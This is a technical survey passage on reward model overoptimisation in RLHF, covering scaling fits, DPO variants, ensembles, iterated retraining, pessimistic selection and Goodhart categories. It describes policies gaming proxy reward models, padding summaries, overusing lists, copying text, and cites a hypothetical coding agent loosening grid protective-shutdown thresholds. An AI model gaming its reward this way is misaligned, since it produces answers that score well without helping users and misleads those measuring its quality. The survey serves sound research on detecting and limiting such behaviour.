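Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, about a third of them on coding, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each. They split each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs and labelled the pairs with their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the labelled pairs.

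The team used each proxy to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of $n$ and fitted $a+b\,f(M)$ to these peaks for ten values of $M$. They also used exponential tilting in place of best-of-$n$. This weights each of the 8,192 answers by $e^{\beta\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation, and it approximates what an ideal reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty would produce. They made the noisy labels by drawing each verdict at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the verdicts.

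The table gives the $R^2$ of four versions of the curve.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
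| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they don't settle the choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, the two fit equally well with clean labels, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy ones. For both larger proxies, statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ with clean labels.

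The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They differ more when extrapolated, since a hundred times more data would add 59% of the rise seen so far under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 74% under $\log M$.

### What else grew with the data

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The growth the team measured could come from more comparisons, more varied prompts, or both. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that adding prompts improved a reward model's best-of-$n$ results more than adding answers per prompt. A developer who buys more comparisons on the same prompts should therefore expect slower growth than these fits imply. The number of training updates also rose, from 1 to 500, but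 that probably matters less, since repeated passes through the same comparisons barely helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A good fit is also weak evidence for the theory's explanation. The experiment compared answers in separate pairs, which in the theoretical model reveals only that each winner beat one rival. Every winner then has the same expected reward, $0.56\sigma$ above average, and collecting more pairs can't raise the gain above that. None of the test answers appeared in a comparison, so in the model choosing among them would gain nothing. The real proxies improved because they learned features of good answers that carry over to new text, and the theory represents this learning only through the stand-in $p$. The experiment provides no estimate of $p$, because the free constant $a$ in the fitted curve absorbs its effect.

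The gold rewards weren't normally distributed. In four prompts that the team examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones. The growth was still slow despite this departure from the theory, which suggests that slow growth may not depend on the theory's exact assumptions.

The experiments involved no policy training or human judges, and both omissions could matter. Hou and colleagues found that gains from training a policy were much smaller than best-of-$n$ gains with the same reward model. In one of their runs, PPO raised a policy's average on five tests only from 50.7 to 52.3. Human judges would disagree in ways that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and under their judgement, faults that the gold model shares with the proxies would count against the policy.

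### Why the formula has a plateau and no fall

Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, moving the policy further doesn't change the ceiling. The theorem doesn't imply that gold reward declines, although Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. In their construction, the proxy score of each answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. For example, answers with a proxy score of 1.2 have an average gold reward of 1.2. Every policy's average gold reward therefore equals its average proxy reward, so further optimisation can't lower it. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some of the answers it selects.

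Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a rule for $n$ that allows for such errors. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-$n$ falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers, and $C$ is larger when the starting policy rarely writes the kind of answers that the good policy would. The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to include a bad answer that the proxy overrates. A proxy that overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and scores the rest perfectly has an error of only $\varepsilon=0.01$, but best-of-8,000 would sample at least one such answer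 55% of the time.

The two terms balance when $n$ is roughly proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If the squared error falls in proportion to $1/M$, the best $n$ grows only as $M^{1/3}$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about twice as many samples. Under the rule $K\approx\log(pM)$, they would justify ten times as many. Huang and colleagues guard against the worst possible arrangement of errors, while Aouad and colleagues assume a proxy without systematic errors. The right growth rate for an ordinary reward model is probably between the two.

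Mroueh also obtains a lower ceiling for gold reward by assuming that the proxy overrates answers more as optimisation moves the policy further from its start. Whether quality falls depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues proved that, if true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, best-of-$n$ keeps improving when the errors are normally distributed, levels off when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and sinks back to the quality of a random answer when the tails are heavier still. A closer correlation between proxy and quality shifts the decline to larger $n$ without removing it. A developer therefore can't tell which case applies from the number of comparisons, but can tell from a sample of answers of known quality, though only for values of $n$ up to the size of the sample.

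### When optimising a poor proxy is worse than doing nothing

In the selection model, a policy with useless data merely fails to improve, but in a related model it can do great harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents that optimise for outcomes in a complex environment where most possible outcomes are bad. An untrained agent is harmless because it lacks the skill to bring about the bad outcomes. A highly capable agent finds the attainable outcome that its objective ranks highest, and if the objective is wrong, that outcome is probably bad. One of their examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid that reduces outages by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns.

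Their main theorem gives the least information that a designer must supply for a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold:

$$\text{bits required}\;\ge\;\frac{D}{p_{\text{att}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and $D$ compares the safety threshold with the results of optimising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, $D$ is 2.3 bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so a $p_{\text{att}}$ of 0.01 requires at least 230 comparisons, and a $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million requires at least 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent the multiplier $1/p_{\text{att}}$ could be in the millions or billions.

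In both models, data becomes useful only when the number of comparisons is large relative to $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that what the data describes is available when the agent has to choose. Both models also have the weakness of treating the rewards of different outcomes as independent. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that this grouping would not help much if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Real reward models learn from broader regularities than shared rewards within groups, so they could need far fewer comparisons.

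Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation together beat the untrained agent, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem guarantees only that such an amount exists, so it supports keeping a KL limit but doesn't help to choose one.

### What slow growth means for buying labels

The table uses $p=0.01$ and calculates the budget from $K\approx\log(pM)$. The last column gives the maximum gain that the data allows.

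| Comparisons | Budget (nats) | Samples per prompt | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.4 | 80 | $2.9\sigma$ |
| 30,000 | 5.7 | 810 | $3.6\sigma$ |
| 300,000 | 8.0 | 8,200 | $4.2\sigma$ |
| 3,000,000 | 10.3 | 82,000 | $4.7\sigma$ |

Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 25%, and going from 300,000 to 3 million raises it by 12%. At the $0.50 per human label in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the second step would cost $1.35 million. With best-of-$n$, approaching the higher ceiling would also take ten times as many samples per prompt. A developer who draws only 16 samples per prompt has a budget of 1.8 nats, which limits the gain to $1.9\sigma$ in every row. More data could still improve the proxy's choice among those 16, which the ceiling doesn't measure.

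The formula also suggests cheaper ways to improve than collecting more labels. Doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $M$, so labels on prompts like those the policy will receive help more than the same number of labels on unrelated prompts. The spread $\sigma$ multiplies the whole gain, so a change in sampling that made the policy's answers vary 12% more in quality without lowering their average would raise the ceiling as much as going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons.

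Before buying more labels, a developer can train proxies on a tenth, a third and all of its existing labels, and measure the best result each achieves on held-out prompts. The subsets should differ in the number of prompts if the new labels will cover new prompts, and in the number of comparisons per prompt if they won't. The developer can then plot the results against $\sqrt{\log M}$ and against $\log M$, and extend the two lines to get a low and a high forecast of the gain from the extra labels.

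## Testing what moves the point where quality peaks

More preference data can improve the answers from optimisation against a reward model. A developer can also train on the comparisons directly, combine several reward models, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, or choose among answers less greedily. Each of these might raise the highest gold reward a policy can reach, or might only delay or soften the decline that follows. A single measurement at the end of training isn't enough to distinguish these effects.

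The table shows three hypothetical changes to the earlier invented reinforcement learning case, in which $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and gold reward peaks at 1.79.

| Change | Peak gold reward | Position of peak (nats) | Gold reward at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Same curve, stretched over 1.6 times the distance | 1.79 | 51 | 1.67 |
| Gold reward levels off after the peak | 1.79 | 20 | 1.79 |
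| Gold reward 20% higher throughout | 2.15 | 20 | 0.95 |

A developer who measured quality only at 100 nats would rank the 20% improvement as the least useful change, although it is the only one that raises peak quality. Stretching or flattening the curve greatly reduces the quality lost by stopping late, which helps only if the developer can't check quality during training and stop at the peak.

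Final proxy scores are an even worse guide, because changing the reward model also changes the scale of its scores. For instance, taking the lowest of several scores reduces the proxy reward without making any answer worse. A fair test therefore uses one gold model to score saved versions of the policy trained with and without the change, then compares the heights and positions of the peaks. It also needs several proxy reward models for each condition.

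A developer can also estimate the curves before training anything. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring answers from the starting policy with both the proxy and a gold model. The scored answers are then reweighted by exponential tilting, as in Aouad and colleagues' work. Repeating the calculation for many values of the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ traces the gold-reward curve of a perfect optimiser. In tests with a single reward, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, though weak penalties needed more. Best-of-n came close to the perfect optimiser's curve, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it. The method can therefore help rank reward models, but it won't locate the peak of a real training run.

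### Training on preferences without a reward model

DPO and its relatives train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The policy doubles as its own reward model, with an implied score of

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

for each answer. Let $z$ be the implied score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$, the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. A variant called IPO minimises $(z-1)^2$, which penalises gaps above 1, and another called SLiC minimises $\max(0,1-z)$, which is zero for such gaps.

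In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using all three losses and seven values of $\lambda$. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, even without a separate reward model to exploit. With weak penalties, most policies did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

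Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is essentially their formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in $d$ but can't identify its exact form. GPT-4 judged only 256 prompts per policy, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, more than enough to hide the difference between the two formulas.

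The choice of formula makes little difference near the peak but matters much more beyond it. In the invented case, the logarithmic formula predicts that the policy loses its whole gain by 148 nats, while a quadratic in $d$ with the same peak predicts this by 80 nats.

Policies with 1 billion parameters began to decline almost immediately, while those with 6.9 billion held up better and showed little or no decline under IPO. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy peaked at about the same KL, because here a larger policy is also a larger reward model. IPO's advantage is harder to explain, because SLiC also removes the incentive to widen a gap beyond 1, yet it declined much as DPO did. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test on DPO and SLiC with a Gemma 2 policy and a dialogue dataset, and both declined again. The repeat did not include IPO, so the evidence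 for its advantage comes from one dataset.

They trace the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a starting policy gives answers A and B equal probability, one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B has the same loss as one that almost always writes C and gives A and B equal shares of the remainder. With real text, nearly every possible answer is unjudged, like C.

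This also makes the peak hard to find from the training data. Among policies of the same size, the accuracy of the implied scores had no clear relation to the win rate. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so length was only one of the features the policies exploited. A developer using these methods has to save versions early in the first pass and judge their answers directly.

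### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an answer that one of them overrates. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all give a second answer 1.3. The averages are 1.4 and 1.3, so averaging still selects the first answer, despite its one suspicious score. Taking the minimum gives 0.9 and 1.3, which selects the second answer. Subtracting half of the variance from the average also selects the second answer, with scores of 1.08 and 1.3.

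Coste and colleagues compared these three rules using five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the single proxies' average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward did not decline within 12,500 samples under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy.

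Both percentages compare quality at 12,500 samples, not at the peaks. With noisy labels, the quality obtained with single proxies had already declined by that point, so using fewer samples would have recovered part of the 75%. With clean labels, it had barely declined, so most of the 30% must come from ensembles achieving higher quality rather than avoiding a decline. The 30% is therefore better evidence that ensembles improve the best attainable quality.

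Under PPO, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward, whereas a single proxy had needed a weight of 0.2. With clean labels, the variance of the scores almost tripled when a policy trained on the plain average, which helps explain these results. The increase suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that only some of the models overrated. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members.

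In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether different random seeds make reward models different enough. They trained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. From each copy, they trained five reward models on each task. The 25 models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two models from different copies chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

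The results below show how often summaries chosen by 3-billion-parameter reward models beat summaries from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3 |
| Average of five from the same copy of T5 | 87.3 |
| Average of five from different copies | 90.0 |

These tests used at most 64 samples, or about 3.2 nats. Quality rarely declines in that range under best-of-n, so the gain probably reflects better selection rather than a delayed decline. The rule for combining scores made little difference. Bradley–Terry scores contain arbitrary constants that can distort the minimum or median, so the team added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

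In reinforcement learning, measurements with a gold model trained on the same preference data showed that declines in quality were most common with single reward models. They were least common with ensembles drawn from different copies of T5, where they occurred only with the smallest reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, showed more overoptimisation. An ensemble that appears to prevent overoptimisation may therefore only have shifted it to errors that the gold model shares.

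### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in behaviour that ensembles did not prevent, even when the members came from different copies of T5. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data used a list format, with almost no difference between preferred and rejected answers. After a policy was trained against the ensemble, roughly half of its answers used lists. A policy trained to summarise posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied much more of the original text. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances of making an error.

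No rule for combining an ensemble's scores can correct an error that every member shares. If every member scores an answer 3.0 when it deserves 1.0, the average and the minimum are both 3.0 and the variance is zero. Disagreement between members is a useful warning near the training data, but models trained on the same comparisons can extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy has moved far from that data.

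The theory matches this pattern. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as $m$ grows, a policy optimised against the average of $m$ independently trained reward models approaches the policy that infinitely many models would produce. The difference in gold reward between the two shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. This limit is the best possible policy if the models' errors average out to zero, but if the models share a bias, it is a policy optimised for that bias.

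The theorem is little help in choosing $m$, because the bound includes a factor that can be as large as $e^{2R/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $R$ is the largest possible score. For $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that is almost 5 billion. The paper reports no new experiments with ensembles either.

Each member of an ensemble has to score every answer, so five members take five times as much compute as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* avoids most of this extra compute by putting three output layers on one shared network. Under PPO, this reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, after one pass through the training data instead of three. However, three layers that use the same hidden state are likely to share even more errors than separate models, and the test could easily have missed these shared errors because the gold model came from the same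 family as the proxy.

A developer who can't afford to train language models from scratch could build an ensemble from public models of different families. The members' errors should vary more than if the models differed only in seed, but they will still share any bias in the preference data. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single reward model that costs as much to run.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

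Another approach is to stop training after a while, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model on text like that which the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gold reward is

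$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

Retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to what a single round would achieve over the same distance. It doesn't change the part of the loss that $\alpha$ captures, because a new reward model still contains random errors that waste some of the optimisation.

In the invented case, the single-round reward of 1.79 at 20 nats would rise to 4.28 if four rounds covered the same total distance. Under these assumptions, the curve for $k$ rounds is the single-round curve enlarged $k$ times in both directions, so four rounds would also move the peak to 321 nats and raise it to 7.2. An average answer more than seven standard deviations above the starting policy's average is implausible, so at least one assumption must fail well before then.

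One weakness is the formula's infinite slope at zero distance, which leads it to predict unlimited gains from ever more and ever shorter rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. A quadratic in $d$, which fitted Rafailov and colleagues' data equally well, gives

$$d\Big(\alpha-\frac{\beta d}{k}\Big)$$

and this can never exceed $\alpha d$. When the two formulas share the same single-round peak, sixteen rounds over 20 nats yield 6.8 under the logarithmic formula but only 3.5 under the quadratic. The predicted value of frequent retraining thus depends on a choice between curves that the evidence can't separate.

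Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most methods with eight different seeds.

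Retraining helped mainly by preventing a collapse in gold reward. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below its starting level, while fourth-round policies that had restarted from the original policy stayed above it. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each time gave the best results. The whole curve then rose from round to round, so this change raised the attainable quality as well as delaying the decline. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

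Pooling also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, which could account for some of its advantage but not all of it. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first-round model, so comparisons of the current policy's answers appear to be more useful than the same number of older ones. However, Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from 1,000 comparisons, and the benefit of retraining may be different with a well-trained reward model.

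Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst, even though it is closest to what the formula assumes. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, so later rounds had fewer different answers to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies brought steady improvement, but the runs that had declined most did not recover.

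The experiment did not meet the formula's conditions, so these results don't refute its prediction. The formula describes short rounds that end before much damage occurs, whereas every round here ran for the same large number of steps. The best method returned to the original policy each round, so preference data accumulated across rounds but distance did not. Testing the formula would require stopping each round near its peak and continuing the next from there.

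Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller models, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging and taking the minimum both did much better, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling the data. Pooling is still simpler, since the policy trains against one reward model instead of four.

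### Choosing answers less greedily

Best-of-n has one setting, $n$, which controls both how many good answers it can find and how strongly it favours rare answers with very high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-c}{\eta}\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score, $\eta$ sets the degree of caution and the cut-off $c$ makes the average weight equal 1. The method estimates $c$ from one batch of answers. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Because the weight grows only linearly with the score, no answer can become more than about $1/\eta$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy, if scores run from 0 to 1.

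Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers are excellent, with a true quality of 0.9, one in 10,000 is worthless, and the rest have a quality of 0.5. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the worthless ones, which it gives 1.0. The table assumes that pessimistic selection has enough samples to work as intended.

| Method | Excellent (%) | Worthless (%) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
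| No selection | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-380 | 94.2 | 3.7 | 0.86 |
| Best-of-8,000 | 44.9 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Pessimistic, $\eta=0.1$ | 5.0 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Pessimistic, $\eta=0.001$ | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Pessimistic, $\eta=0.00001$ | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |

Best-of-n works best with 380 samples, and with 8,000 its answers are worse than with no selection. Pessimistic selection with $\eta=0.001$, the theoretically recommended value here, does slightly better, by 0.02, and more samples don't harm it. However, it needs around 11,500 samples to do so, about thirty times as many as best-of-380. It also depends on setting $\eta$ correctly, because the method always selects the worthless answers when $\eta$ is very small and hardly selects at all when it is large.

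Pessimistic selection has a stronger guarantee than best-of-n. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error, pessimistic selection falls short of a good comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. In general, best-of-n can guarantee only a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the ideal $n$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold would therefore reduce the maximum shortfall tenfold for pessimistic selection, but less than fivefold for best-of-n. To choose the ideal $\eta$, a developer would have to use answers of known quality to estimate $\varepsilon$ and how often the starting policy writes good answers.

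In experiments on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while pessimistic selection did not show this decline. The team saw similar behaviour with several tasks, policies and reward models. Pessimistic selection also reached a higher best accuracy in several cases, but its consistent benefit was that a large $n$ did not reduce accuracy. For a developer who can use labelled prompts to find the best $n$, that benefit is mostly protection against choosing $n$ badly.

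### Which effects recur in other experiments

Ensembles have the broadest support among the changes described here. They improved results for Pythia policies following instructions, T5 and PaLM 2 policies writing summaries and dialogue, and a policy from the OPT family. The claim that they eliminate overoptimisation comes only from Coste and colleagues' simulated setting, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results with human preference data contradict it.

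Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results in several independent setups. The evidence on policy size is mixed, and the effect of a KL penalty probably depends on the reward model and the training settings.

The evidence for retraining between rounds is careful, but it comes from one simulated setup with small models and a single gold model. Only one team has tested pessimistic selection, though on several tasks. A developer who adopts either method should measure its benefit rather than assume the published gain will carry over.

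### Training against a correctness check

Reinforcement learning is more predictable when the reward is a check of correctness, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Devvrit, Madaan and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such training, where a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour. They fitted S-shaped curves to performance on held-out problems as compute increased. A curve of this kind can take the form

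$$P(C)=P_0+\frac{A-P_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

where $P_0$ is the initial performance, $C$ is the compute, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and $b$ sets the steepness.

These constants separate changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help the policy reach it sooner. If a change halves $C_{\text{mid}}$, the policy reaches every level of performance with half the compute but still has the same ceiling. Devvrit and colleagues found that the choice of training recipe could affect the ceiling, while details such as problem order, normalisation and loss averaging mainly affected efficiency. They combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and correctly predicted the performance of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from smaller-scale training.

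An S-shaped curve has no peak because it levels off at its ceiling. That is reasonable when the training reward and the final measure are the same kind of check, so that a policy can't easily improve one while harming the other. With a learned reward model, the curve might predict the proxy reward just as accurately while answer quality fell. Forecasting quality would still require measuring it separately, and each new reward model could move the peak.

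## Interpreting the decline and the limits of the forecast

An overoptimisation curve shows how much gold reward fell in an experiment, but not why. The cause matters when extending the curve past the last measurement. If the reward model makes only random errors, more optimisation still improves the answers, though by less than one would expect from the scores. If the policy has moved into text that the reward model can't score accurately, more optimisation may make the answers much worse.

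### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Similarly, part of the score of the highest-scoring answer among 100 probably comes from random error in its favor.

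Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a range in which the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary winds but read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting storm damage. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores can fail in the same way once answers become longer than any in its training data.

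In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, altering students' grades doesn't teach them anything. Similarly, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The equivalent for a reward model is a policy that learns how the model scores answers and writes to get a high score instead of to help the user.

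### Why noise alone can't lower quality

Let $X$ be an answer's true quality and $Z$ an independent scoring error, both measured from their averages, so that the proxy score is $X+Z$. To find how much of a high score is real, divide the quality into a fixed share $w$ of the score and a remainder:

$$X=w\,(X+Z)+\text{remainder}$$

The covariance between the remainder and the score is $\mathrm{Var}(X)-w\,[\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)]$. This is zero when

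$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, zero covariance means that the remainder is independent of the score. The remainder then averages zero at every score, so an answer with score $s$ has expected quality $ws$.

When quality and error have the same variance, $w$ is one half, and half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in quality. The table shows this case for best-of-n, with quality and error each having a standard deviation of 1.

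| Samples | Proxy score of the chosen answer | True quality | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality never falls. More noise brings $w$ closer to zero without making it negative. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula and showed that it also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded. Since the gold reward in their experiments did fall, they concluded that either the noise violates these assumptions or another Goodhart effect is present.

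*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here, the correction multiplies each score by $w$. This makes the forecast accurate, but it changes the ranking of the answers only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, one answer scores 3.0 with a noise variance of 3, and another scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 1. The corrected scores are 0.75 and 1.0, so the second answer is the better choice. Penalising disagreement within an ensemble works in a similar way.

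### Reading the fitted constants

Gao and colleagues interpret the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in their formulas in terms of different Goodhart effects. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to the distance $d$, and they attribute the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy's answers move away from the proxy's training data. Under this interpretation, larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$ because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately. Wolf and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since 1,000 comparisons of the current policy's answers improved a reward model more than 1,000 older comparisons did.

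This explanation of the decline remains an interpretation, because the original experiment didn't vary the noise separately from the unfamiliarity of the answers. Gao and colleagues also expect causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their data, so the curve can't be used to separate those two either.

The interpretation of $\alpha$ has another problem. If the errors were only independent noise, the team's recalibration of the proxy scores would already have made most of the correction $w$, leaving little of the gap for $\alpha$ to explain.

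The reinforcement learning formula also mixes the two constants whenever the unit of distance changes. Multiplying every distance by $k$ leaves the curve the same but turns $\alpha$ into

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha+\beta\log k}{k}$$

Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats makes $k$ about 1.20. In the invented example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the constants become 0.89 and 0.33. The new $\alpha$ depends on $\beta$, so if $\alpha$ is the same for every proxy in nats, it differs slightly between proxies in bits. A measurement of noise alone wouldn't change in this way. The best-of-n formula doesn't mix its two constants like this, because a change of unit rescales each one separately.

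### When a KL limit gives no protection

Gui and colleagues proved that noise can lower quality under best-of-n if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as they do under a power law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds an error to the true goal, as above, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the effect is strong, meaning that among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

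Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not guarantee protection against overoptimisation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from scoring errors and not from true quality, such a policy can reach the target without being any better than the original.

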